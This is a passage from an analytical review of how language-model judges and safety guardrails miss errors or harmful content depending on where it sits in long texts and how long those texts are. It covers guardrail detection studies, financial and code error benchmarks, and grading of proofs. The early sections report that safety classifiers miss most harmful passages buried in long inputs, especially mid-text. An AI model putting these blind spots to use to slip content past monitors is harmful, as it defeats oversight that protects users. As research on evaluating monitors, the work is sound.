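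On average, the guardrails detected 76% of the harmful passages in 256-word texts and 25% in 32,768-word texts. To test whether length itself caused the drop, Chen and colleagues also filled whole texts with copies of the same harmful passage. In these texts, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the decline in the main test therefore came from the harmful passage's shrinking share of the text. The same could be true of GPT-4o's decline on longer responses, since the needle test has no such control.

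As texts lengthened from 256 to 16,384 words, the middle deficit rose from 6.7 to 30.9 points for users' messages and from 0.1 to 17.9 points for chatbots' replies. (Chen and colleagues count the three inner positions together as the middle.) Some of this growth is unavoidable, because a passage of 100 or 200 words can't move very far in a text of 256 words.

The guardrails did well at both ends of users' messages, much like GPT-4o in the needle test. But at 32,768 words, detection at the end fell to 31%, from 55% at half that length. Several guardrails also returned many unusable answers at 32,768 words, so position may not be the only cause of the drop.

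With chatbots' replies, detection was highest at the start at every length, and the end was no better than the middle. The 17.9-point deficit must then come almost entirely from the start. If the end and the middle are equal, the start is ahead by about

$$2 \times 17.9 \approx 36 \text{ points}.$$

Huang and colleagues found the opposite for the Skywork classifier, which also judged replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails rely mainly on safety cues at the beginning of a reply. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence that one-directional attention alone does not explain why some models favour the end, since the guardrails are also built on language models with that kind of attention.

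The counts of passages and texts imply that each harmful passage appeared at only one position. Each combination of length and position had about 70 harmful replies, so a 36-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the sample is too small to measure a gap of a few points.

The guardrails also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives detection rates for seven of them, combining users' messages and chatbots' replies. The last column describes the effect of position in texts of about 8,000 and 16,000 words.

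| Guardrail | Detection at 256 words | Detection at 16,384 words | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77% | 20% | Middle deficit of 44 points |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88% | 50% | Middle deficit of 38 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% | 50% | Middle deficit of 38 points |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 79% | Robust |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 74% | Robust |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 2% | Near zero everywhere |
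| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 0% | Near zero everywhere |

NemotronReasoning-4B detected about 20% of harmful passages overall, with a middle deficit of 44 points, which implies that it caught nearly half of those at the ends and very few in between. It writes a rationale with its verdict, and GuardReasoner-8B writes out a chain of reasoning, so explaining a verdict doesn't guarantee that a model covers the text evenly. ShieldGemma-9B had no middle deficit at 16,384 words only because it labelled every text safe.

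These results don't translate directly into detection rates for ordinary errors, because a request for help with a crime stands out more among unrelated encyclopedia articles than a wrong date does in a report. The guardrails' detection rates were also about 2 to 4 percentage points higher when the Wikipedia text was on a topic related to the harmful passage.

### Judges that react mainly to the start, or hardly to position at all

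GPT-4o's pattern of a weak middle and two strong ends doesn't hold in every task. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges saw an answer and the reasoning behind it, then decided whether the answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers when the reasoning was left unchanged. Inserting statements at the end of the reasoning lowered this to 39.2%, while inserting them at the start lowered it to 18.4%, a drop more than three times as large. The other judges also reacted more to insertions at the start.

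According to the paper, this happens because an early error casts doubt on every later step, while a late one leaves the earlier steps intact. If so, GPT-4o could have noticed the statements equally often in both places but given the early ones more weight. The needle test can't distinguish noticing from weighting either, because it records only which response the judge preferred. When models must list the errors they find, they again do worst in the middle, as He and colleagues found with financial documents.

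*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that position made little difference to rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The study compared adding material at the end of an answer with working the same material into the answer. When the amounts were similar, the reward in medicine changed by 41.4 points with the material at the end and 40.3 with it inside. In science, the changes were 19.5 and 18.4 points. In writing and dialogue, the gaps were 4 to 12 points, but the answers with material inside were also 14% to 17% longer. The paper concludes that position is "at most a second-order term".

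If this judge had largely ignored the middle of an answer, material added inside the answer should have changed the reward much less. But the medical comparison had only 35 items, and the scientific one had 108. The additions were also large. In an earlier round that used unequal amounts, the smaller additions were the ones inside the answer, and even they made up about 18% of the response. That is much harder to overlook than one false sentence.

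## When a model must list every error in a document, where does it miss most?

Where a model misses most depends on the task. Most models that listed errors in financial documents did worst in the middle, while models looking for security flaws in code did worst towards the end. Models that marked mistakes in translations reported fewer as the input grew, which could mean they missed errors throughout or stopped partway.

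### Errors in financial documents

FinED-Bench, by He and colleagues, is the most direct test on prose. Its main set has 973 financial documents with 4,123 planted errors.

The researchers split each document into fragments and had GPT-4o insert errors into some of them, partly to spread the errors evenly through the text. GPT-4o then checked each altered sentence in context, and five finance experts removed unsuitable errors, with three experts reviewing each error. All the documents date from after February 2025, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the originals.

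The 15 kinds of error fall into three groups. General errors, such as an impossible date or a missing number, need no expertise to spot. Domain errors include misused financial terms and wrong units. Reasoning errors include totals that don't add up and clauses that contradict each other.

A model gets credit only if it identifies both the sentence containing an error and the type of error. GPT-4o flagged a sentence that measured waste incineration in "square meters per day", but got no credit because it called the problem a format error instead of a unit error.

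GPT-4o found 67% of the errors, more than any other model, but only 38% of its reports were correct. For a document with four errors, it would make about seven reports, and fewer than three would be correct. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, found 38% of the errors when it could reason step by step before answering ("thinking"), and 51% of its reports were correct. These models are now old, and He and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on a small English set, where it found half of 198 errors.

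They also divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an end. The table shows their results in percent, and the last column shows how far the middle falls short, in percentage points.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End | Middle deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 9.32 | 12.01 | 16.75 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 | 5.7 |
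| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 7.76 | 6.01 | 9.11 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.52 | 4.95 | 7.23 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.70 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 | −8.5 |
| DianJin-R1-7B (finance model) | 2.48 | 2.12 | 5.45 | 1.8 |
| Fin-R1 (finance model) | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

For Qwen3-14B, for example, the middle deficit is

$$\frac{22.67 + 20.63}{2} - 13.07 = 8.58 \text{ points}.$$

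He et al. conclude that models find errors best at the end of a document, less well at the beginning and worst in the middle. The averages across the nine rows are 10.4% for the end, 7.1% for the beginning and 6.5% for the middle, so the end has the clearest lead and the beginning is barely ahead of the middle.

Six of the nine models scored lower in the middle than in either of the other two positions. GPT-4o-mini scored zero in both the beginning and the middle, Qwen3-14B without thinking did worst at the beginning, and GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle. The position table does not include GPT-4o, the strongest model on the main benchmark.

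### How far to trust the position table

He and colleagues don't name the metric in this table, but the figures are probably detection rates. All eight nonzero results for the beginning correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 322. For instance, 22.67% is 73 out of 322. All but one of the nonzero results for the middle fit a total of 283 in the same way, and all but one of those for the end fit 955. Precision and F1 also depend on how many errors a model reports, so their denominators would differ from model to model.

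If this is right, the end contains about three times as many errors as either of the other segments, despite the effort to spread them evenly. The table also can't cover the whole benchmark with the usual scoring, because Qwen3-14B found 37.5% of all the errors, and an overall rate can't exceed the rate in the best segment, which is 22.7%. The table must use a harder subset or a stricter way of counting.

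With these totals, Qwen3-14B's score for the middle of the document is about three standard errors below its scores for the beginning and the end, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For the other models that do worse in the middle, the gap between the beginning and the middle could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that each segment contains different errors, and nobody moved the same error between segments. Agreement between models is only weak evidence of a position effect, because they all read the same documents. If the errors in the middle happened to be harder to find, most models would do worse there.

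The mix of error types alone could have a large effect. On the full benchmark, Qwen3-14B found 49.8% of general errors and 22.6% of reasoning errors. Suppose that reasoning errors took the place of general errors in the middle, so that their share was 30 percentage points higher than at the ends. The detection rate in the middle would then be lower by

$$0.30 \times (49.8 - 22.6) \approx 8 \text{ points},$$

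even if position had no effect. Some of the reasoning errors are also contradictions between distant passages, which don't belong to any single segment.

The results by length have a similar weakness. The best F1 score was about 58% to 60% on research reports, which are short, and 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. But a prospectus differs from a research report in much more than length. Regulatory documents were an exception to the trend, with a best score of 50%, and He and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar regulations in training. (Showing the models one chunk at a time didn't raise their average score.)

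### Security flaws towards the end of a file

In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved the same error to different positions in files of computer code. The errors were three common kinds of security vulnerability, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input such as a search box.

They began with 794 real files and six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The models were less likely to find a vulnerability when it was deeper in the file or the file was larger. These two factors are hard to separate in real files, since a vulnerability can only be 20,000 characters deep in a file that is longer than that.

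For a controlled test, the researchers chose 15 vulnerabilities, five of each kind, and put each in a block of about 500 characters. They then built files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters around each block, using other code from the same file or project. They moved the block through each file in 500-character steps, which gave 106 versions per vulnerability (8 + 16 + 32 + 50), and ran every model on every version five times.

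In the largest files, the three most accurate models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3) found vulnerabilities mainly near the beginning and tended to miss those near the end. Sovrano and colleagues call this the "lost in the end" effect. Its strength varied by model and type of vulnerability.

The results appear as heat maps and regression curves, without detection rates for each position, so readers can't calculate any drop in detection in the middle. The curves couldn't have shown a weak middle, because each can only rise or fall along the whole file. The heat maps are better evidence because they could have shown detection recovering at the end.

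The fullness of the context window doesn't explain the pattern. A 25,000-character file takes up most of Llama 3's window but only about 5% of GPT-4o's, and both models did better at the beginning. Veseli and colleagues had found that Llama-3-70B, when its window was full, instead solved puzzles best at the end.

The instructions may explain part of it. The prompt asked whether any line might contain the vulnerability and left room for only one line in the answer. A model that reports the first suspicious line will often miss a late vulnerability, even if it reads the whole file equally well. Suppose it always recognises the real vulnerability but has a 2% chance of wrongly suspecting any other block. It then reports a vulnerability in block $k$ only if it suspected none of the earlier blocks, so its detection rate is

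$$d(k) = 0.98^{\,k-1}.$$

In a file of 50 blocks, this is 100% for the first block, 62% for the 25th and 37% for the last.

The models' wrong answers are consistent with this explanation. In files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters, the lines they wrongly flagged were mostly in the first 6,000 characters, whereas in shorter files they were spread throughout. Sovrano and colleagues suggest instead that the models learned where to look from real code, in which vulnerabilities usually occur within the first 10,000 characters. Either way, the models were more likely to flag early lines, which alone would raise their detection rate at the beginning.

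When the researchers split the real files into chunks and asked about each one separately, the models' detection rates rose by a relative average of over 37%. On one kind of vulnerability, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 19% to 38%. False reports also increased. Because a model gives one answer per chunk instead of one per file, some of the gain may come from the extra guesses.

### Fewer reports on longer translations

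In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) tested how input length affects the number of errors a judge reports. They used machine translations in which human experts had marked the mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o checked the same translations in segments of one or a few sentences, as whole documents, and in random groups of five documents. These inputs averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens respectively, counting both the original and the translation.

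All three models reported far fewer errors when the inputs were longer, even though the translations were the same each time and a consistent judge would have reported about the same total. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also became less accurate at ranking translation systems. Unlike the comparison of research reports with prospectuses, this test isolates the effect of length.

The models may have kept their error reports to the length of ordinary chatbot replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reports averaged about 300 tokens per document when it checked the whole text at once, but about 1,000 when it checked the text in segments. Domhan and Zhu note that 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens.

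Another of their experiments supports this idea. They left the whole document in the prompt but asked the model to check only one sentence at a time. The number of reported errors varied much less with length, especially for GPT-4o, and on long inputs the reports matched the human markings better. The models could evidently use any part of a long input when they were asked about it, but they left errors out when they had to cover the whole input in one answer.

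Domhan and Zhu didn't analyse which parts of the text had fewer reports, and very different position effects could produce the same drop. Suppose a text has 21 errors, seven in each third, and the judge reports only seven. If it reports errors in order and stops after seven, it finds 100% of the errors in the first third and none in the other two. The middle deficit is 50 points, even though the judge misses as many errors in the last third as in the middle. If it picks the most serious errors from the whole text, it might find about a third of the errors in each part, and the deficit would be close to zero.

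The data for such an analysis exist, because the researchers located the reported errors to compare them with the human markings. They searched the translation for the words the model had quoted. In one set of long inputs, about 86% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's quotations occurred only once in the translation, and the rest had several possible locations.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, first asked the models for the location of each error. For at least 80% of the locations, the text there didn't match the words the model had quoted. The researchers then searched for the quoted words and used the first match. This is a reasonable way to measure agreement with human annotators, but in a position test it would make the judge seem to catch more errors near the beginning, because any report about a repeated phrase would count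 towards its first occurrence.

The newer models in their study still had trouble marking errors in long passages. On one public test set, the F1 score for overlapping error markings was 0.51 between two human annotators and 0.39 to 0.44 between a model and a human. For minor errors, it was 0.33 between humans and at most 0.17 between a model and a human. Two of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, ran with reasoning switched off. The low agreement between humans is a drawback of testing on natural errors, because when a judge misses an error that one expert marked, another expert might not have marked it either.

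### Flaws in scientific papers

Planted errors avoid that disagreement. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 insert subtle errors into machine-learning papers so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held. Each model then tried to find its own errors without access to its earlier work, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. The final benchmark has 713 altered versions of papers with one error each, 448 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 by GPT-5. Some papers appear in both sets.

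Five models received the papers as PDFs and returned up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5's list contained the error in 39% of cases, compared with 35% for DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, 23% for Grok 4, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages and Gemini only four, which explains part of the gap. When only the top three passages counted, GPT-5 scored 19% and Gemini 16%. The models would probably score higher on ordinary mistakes, since the benchmark deliberately leaves out easier errors.

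Xi and colleagues didn't analyse the five models' results by position, but they recorded the section of the paper for every error that went through the earlier filtering. We can use those counts to work out how often each of the two models that inserted errors found its own. The table covers errors involving only one section, with the number of errors in brackets.

| Section with the error | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found by GPT-5 |
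|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 60% (40) | 53% (17) |
| Literature review | 36% (45) | 52% (23) |
| Methods | 51% (1,273) | 56% (541) |
| Experiments and results | 34% (469) | 39% (257) |

Both models found errors in the methods about 17 points more often than errors in the experiments and results, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance. The gap could reflect weaker detection later in the text, since results usually come after methods, but the sections also contained different errors, and Xi and colleagues think those in the results tended to be subtler. Many machine-learning papers also have long appendices, so the results section may not be near the end of the file.

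Errors of this kind don't have a single position either. In a paper about reviewers who collude to get each other's papers, Gemini changed a formula so that a reviewer's stated preference had much less influence on who reviewed what. This undermined the paper's claims about how well collusion works, which appeared in several places. A model could also get credit for pointing to those claims. Grok 4 succeeded by listing seven passages, the sixth of which was the altered formula.

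### The position of the evidence

Some judges check a text against other documents, such as a summary against the several news articles it covers. They might miss an error because of its position in the text or because of the position of the source passage that contradicts it. For example, if the last sentence of a summary gives the wrong number of casualties, the judge might miss it because it is at the end of the summary, or because the right number is in the middle of the third article.

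*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the second possibility. GPT-4o judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels. They ranked the source documents, or the sections of a single long source, by similarity to the summary, then put the most similar one first, in the middle or last.

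The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Guessing would score 50%.

| Source documents | Original order | Most similar first | Most similar in the middle | Most similar last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| Medical papers | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
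| News articles | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| News articles with conflicting accounts | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Average | 62.1% | 63.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |

On average, accuracy was lowest when the most similar document was in the middle, but the drop was only 1.5 points. Of the three arrangements, this one was strictly the worst in only two of the five collections. Each collection has only 40 to 377 labelled summaries, so differences of a few points could be chance. In several collections, the judge was also only slightly better than guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

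Wan and colleagues also infer that the judge favours the beginning, but their figures don't support this. They argue that accuracy changed least from the original order when the most similar document came first, yet the average change was 3.2 points with that document first and 3.0 with it last. The measure also treats gains and losses alike. On the medical papers, for example, accuracy rose in all three arrangements.

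They recommend checking the summary against each source separately and keeping the highest score, so their order can't affect the result. This averaged 63.3% accuracy across eight collections, almost the same as the 64.1% for checking against all the sources at once.

GPT-4o is far behind current models, so its results may not apply to them. Repeating the experiment would only require reordering the sources, but no one seems to have published a repeat with newer models.

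The position of the evidence also complicates tests that move an error within a summary. Summaries often follow the order of their sources, so if an error is in the middle of the summary, the evidence against it is likely to be in the middle of the sources too. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could test all nine combinations of three error positions and three evidence positions.

The same study found that models writing summaries were often less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last ones. If judges are also worst at using evidence from the middle, they will be weakest where the summaries contain the most errors.

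### Different results from the same model

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting patterns, because GPT-4o appears in most of these studies. It did worst in the middle when Huang and colleagues had it compare responses, and worst towards the end when it looked for vulnerabilities. It reported fewer errors as translations got longer, and the order of source documents had only a small average effect on its accuracy. The studies used different 2024 versions of GPT-4o, but their tasks differed much more.

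One likely reason is the number of answers a judge may give. A judge comparing two responses gives one verdict on everything it has read, so stopping early has no benefit. A judge that may name only one line can stop at the first plausible candidate, which makes it more likely to miss later errors. A judge that must list every error may stop when its list reaches a typical length, or leave out the errors that seem least important.

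One could test this by repeating the vulnerability experiment, changing only the prompt to ask for every suspicious line instead of one. If the models then found late vulnerabilities as often as early ones, they would have missed the late ones before because they stopped at the first candidate. If they still missed the late ones, the cause would more likely be how they process long files. Running the same prompt on the files without the vulnerability would show how often the models flag harmless code at each position.

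## Does an error cost more at the start of a text than at the end?

An early error sometimes lowers the score more than a late one, but usually not by much. In a test of seven models on short texts, two deducted more for a change in the first half than for one in the second, by up to 5 or 6 points out of 100. For the other five, the difference was about a point or less. Irrelevant statements placed before a chain of reasoning did far more damage than the same statements placed after it, but the judges seem to have reacted mostly to the interruption rather than to errors. A larger penalty for an early error can be correct if later parts of the text depend on it.

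### One altered sentence

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, gave judges two versions of a text that differed in one sentence and asked them to score the versions' similarity in meaning from 0 to 100. The researchers altered the sentence by inserting "not" ("Caesar was a Roman general" became "Caesar was not a Roman general"), swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place, language or date with another from the same article.

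The sentences came from the middle of Wikipedia articles. The researchers varied the position by changing how many neighbouring sentences they kept, from zero to nine on each side. For example, the altered sentence opened the text when they kept none before it and nine after it. They also made versions in which the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated article. Seven models, three alterations, two kinds of surroundings and 100 positions make 4,200 settings, and each model scored at least 100 texts in each setting.

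This task depends less on finding errors than proofreading does. The judge sees both versions and doesn't need to know which is true, so the score mainly reflects how much the change matters to it. In a check, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, gave identical texts a score of 100 more than 99% of the time, so the penalty is the number of points below 100.

The researchers compared the scores for alterations in the first half of the text with those for alterations in the second half, separately for each combination of model, alteration and surroundings. The difference was statistically significant in 31 of 42 comparisons, and most of the exceptions came from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Significance means little here, because each half covers 45 positions and at least 4,500 scores, so even very small differences can be statistically significant.

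With the original surroundings, the extra penalty for early alterations was at most about one point for five of the models. It reached 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma 4, both for negation. GPT-4o's scores varied most between the two ends of the text, shifting by up to 16.5 points on average when the negated sentence was first instead of last. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the shift was under 3 points for every pair of mirrored positions.

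GPT-5.6 Sol's scores vary little with the position of an error partly because it scores leniently. In texts of 15 to 19 sentences with one negation, it gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, so position could make little difference. GPT-4o scored only 16% of these pairs that high. Texts of two or three sentences are a better test of GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave a single sentence and its negation an average of 52, so its scores for these short texts were probably low enough to vary with position, but they hardly did.

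A one-point difference does not matter in practice for a single text. When the judges scored the same pairs of single sentences twice, the two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the model.

The texts had at most 19 sentences, or roughly 400 words, so the study doesn't show whether the effect grows, shrinks or reverses in a 6,000-word report. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised early alterations more than later ones even in texts of five sentences or fewer, so difficulty with long inputs can't be the cause.

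The comparisons also can't show whether a judge gives less weight to changes in the middle of a text, because that would affect both halves equally and cancel out. GPT-4o's tendency to penalise early changes more is therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' test, in which it gave less weight to the middle when comparing long responses.

### Surroundings and scoring bands

Unrelated surrounding text reduced Gemma 4's position effect, and GPT-4o's for negation. For the other two alterations, GPT-4o's effect reversed, and it penalised late changes more than early ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had shown no position effect for negation with the original surrounding text, but with unrelated text it deducted 0.9 points more for early negations than for late ones.

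Judges were also more lenient overall when the surrounding text was unrelated to the altered sentence. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that this is because related text can contradict it. A claim that O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway conflicts with a passage about O'Hare as an airline hub, but not with an article about the film *Goodfellas*.

Contradictions might explain part of the position effect too. An altered sentence at the start of a text appears with the sentences that followed it in the article, while one at the end appears with those that came before it. If writers tend to state a point and then elaborate on it, a negation at the start will contradict more of the rest of the text. The researchers didn't test this, but it would fit the smaller effect for negation when the surrounding text is unrelated.

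The prompt mattered even more. It divided the scale into four bands (0–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100) and described each one. When the researchers removed only the bands, Gemma 4's extra penalty for early negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Its average penalty for negation also fell, from 19 points to 9, but that accounts for only part of the change, because the extra penalty also fell from about a third of the average to a tenth.

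Bands can turn a slight preference into a large difference in scores. GPT-4o tended to pick numbers at the edges of the bands, and 78% of its scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76. Suppose that moving a negation to the first half of a text makes GPT-4o choose the next band down in 21% of cases and has no effect in the rest. The average score then falls by

$$0.21 \times 25 \approx 5.3 \text{ points},$$

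which is the size of the effect that the researchers measured. They didn't try GPT-4o without the bands, so this remains a guess.

One alternative prompt had Gemma 4 break each text down into simple statements of the form "subject, relation, object". A program, rather than the judge, then scored each pair of texts by the share of statements they had in common. This formula gives every statement the same weight, wherever it appears. But Gemma 4 often extracted different statements from the same text on different passes, so pairs of identical texts averaged only 58 out of 100. Pairs with an altered sentence outscored identical pairs of the same length 37% to 41% of the time, so the method could barely detect the alterations.

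### Irrelevant statements before and after the reasoning

The largest reported preference for the start comes from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. In that study, GPT-4o became much less willing to accept an answer when the researchers inserted true but irrelevant general facts before the reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in an adult skeleton. In other versions, the researchers made some or all of these statements false, for example by giving the Earth's orbit as 100 days.

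The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted. The answers were to 500 factual questions, and 44.8% of them were correct. "False" refers to the version labelled as having only false statements.

| Judge | No insertion | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
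| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The judges were much more sensitive to an interruption at the start of a text than at the end, but there is no sign that they penalised falsehood more at the start. Averaged over the six judges, inserting true statements lowered acceptance by 21 points at the start and 7 at the end. Making the statements false lowered it by a further 2.5 points at the start and 4.2 at the end. It is better to treat the true statements as a matched control for the false ones than as "counterfactual content", the term used in the paper's discussion of position, which makes the result look like a reaction to early errors.

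Some of these judges accepted so few answers even after true statements that false ones could hardly lower the rate further. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, accepted only 1% when the true statements came at the start. The three Qwen judges' acceptance rates had plenty of room to fall, and false statements lowered them by an average of 7 points at the start and 10 at the end.

GPT-4o's results for false statements at the start are odd. It accepted 18.4% of answers when all the statements were true, 13.4% when one was false and 8.6% when two were. It accepted 7.8% in the next version but 23.4% in the version labelled as entirely false, more than with true statements. In the paper's printed wording, the "entirely false" version still correctly calls the Pacific the largest ocean, while the version before it calls the Pacific the smallest. The labels may have been swapped, but that wouldn't explain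 why one clause about the Pacific made a difference of almost 16 points, which chance is very unlikely to produce with 500 answers.

Disruption seems to affect GPT-4o more than falsity does. True statements at the start lowered its acceptance by 30 points, and false ones lowered it by at most 11 points more.

The answer format also encouraged rejection, because the judges could reply only "certain" or "uncertain", without reasoning first, and "uncertain" counted as rejecting the answer. A strange opening might lead a judge to reply "uncertain" even if it would not have labeled the answer wrong. The researchers inserted statements only at the two ends, so the results don't show how judges treat the middle.

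### When later steps depend on the error

If an early error casts doubt on every later step, as the paper suggests, a larger penalty can be right. In a proof with $n$ steps, each relying on the one before, an error at step $k$ undermines

$$n - k + 1$$

steps, including its own. In a ten-step proof, an error at step 2 undermines nine steps and an error at step 9 only two. A grader who gives one point for each sound step would be right to deduct much more for the early error.

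Researchers who label errors in reasoning disagree about how to treat the steps after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole text up to each point, so once an error occurs, every later label is also "wrong". *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first wrong step. In its example, a model drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression in step 2, then carries out valid operations on the wrong expression. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) judges each later step by how it uses the error. If a model wrongly claims to hear a dog bark, a step that uses the bark to choose an answer is also wrong, but a step that only restates the reasoning so far can still count as correct.

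In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and had human experts grade them out of 7. They penalized gaps in fundamental parts of a proof more heavily, because such gaps usually lead to lost points on other criteria too.

Fundamental steps often come early, but not always. One of the paper's worked examples is a proof about the digits of a large number, edited to remove the remark that the number has at most $k$ digits. The remark appears near the start of the original solution, but only the last item of the marking scheme depends on it, so the edited proof loses only one point.

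A late flaw can even lose more marks than an early one. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) print a marking scheme for another problem from the same olympiad. A solution can score at most 6 out of 7 if it doesn't justify its opening simplification, and at most 5 if its proof of the lemma at the end is flawed.

Markers also disagree about how much credit to give for correct work that follows from a mistake. In a case from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), a student substituted a wrong value into a calculation of a magnetic or electric field and used the result to calculate an acceleration. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the mistake as a minor numerical error, gave credit for the later work and awarded 4 out of 5. The human marker judged that the mistake invalidated both results and awarded 1. By the human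 marker's standard, the model deducted too little for an early error, as happened with the trigonometry solution in Mao and colleagues' study.

### Do early errors really spoil what follows?

Whether later steps depend on an error varies from text to text, as experiments on models' own reasoning show. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that models' final answers were 40% less accurate when the first step pointed to a wrong answer. Hard questions could cause both wrong first steps and wrong answers, but a large gap in accuracy remained among questions of similar difficulty.

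They also replaced the model's first step with a correct conclusion it had written, after removing the sentences that stated the answer outright. In some versions, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. A small DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct text and 28.5% with the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. An early error can therefore mislead a model badly, but the altered step contained a nearly complete solution with the wrong result, which is more likely to mislead a model than an ordinary slip.

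Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found that later errors reduced accuracy more, the opposite of what the argument from dependence predicts. They inserted an arithmetic error into a correct solution to a school maths problem and had Qwen2.5-7B continue from there. In four-step solutions, accuracy fell from a baseline of 95.75% by 15 points after an error in step 2, by 30 after one in step 3 and by 52 after one in step 4. The researchers conclude that the model often detected and corrected early errors but was less able to correct late ones.

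These two studies don't contradict each other, because Liao and colleagues didn't plant errors in later steps for comparison, and the results for four-step solutions don't include errors in step 1. Both studies measured how an error affects the model writing the solution, not a judge reading it. The lesson for a judge is that an early error may have no consequences. If the writer corrected it two lines later, the rest of the text doesn't depend on it.

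LLM judges don't always take such corrections into account. Ma and colleagues built an automatic grader for olympiad proofs, based on OpenAI's o3 model, and examined 50 solutions that it scored very differently from human experts. Some solutions began with a failed attempt, followed by a valid proof. The experts graded the final proof, but the grader penalised the failed attempt and sometimes gave a score close to zero. In a geometry solution with a valid approach, the grader treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unproven because of one mislabelled point.

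### Errors that nothing depends on

The argument from dependence can't justify a larger penalty for an early error that nothing later depends on. If a report gives the wrong opening year for a bridge and never uses that year again, the reader is left with one false belief, whether the year appears on the first page or the last. Under the one-point-per-step rule, the report loses one point in either case.

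The changes in both main experiments were isolated in this sense. Aksoy and colleagues altered one sentence and left the others as they were, so no later sentence was derived from the altered one. In the reasoning-chain experiment, no step used the length of the Earth's orbit or the number of bones in the body. Dependence therefore can't justify the extra penalties that GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave early changes.

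Another possible defence is that an opening sentence affects how a reader understands the rest. If a text begins by denying that Caesar was a general, a reader may take the account of his campaigns that follows as ironic or confused. This might justify a somewhat larger penalty for some negations. It is a poor defence of Gemma 4's extra penalty, which almost disappeared when the researchers removed the scoring bands but kept the same texts and definition of similarity.

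The second defence is that a strange opening is evidence about the writer. A chain of reasoning that starts with facts about bones and oceans suggests that something has gone wrong with the model that wrote it. The same facts at the end are less worrying, because the model has already reached its answer. A judge that can't check the answer itself might reasonably reject more answers when the opening is strange. But DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected far more than the insertions warranted. Its acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1%, when almost 45% of the answers were correct.

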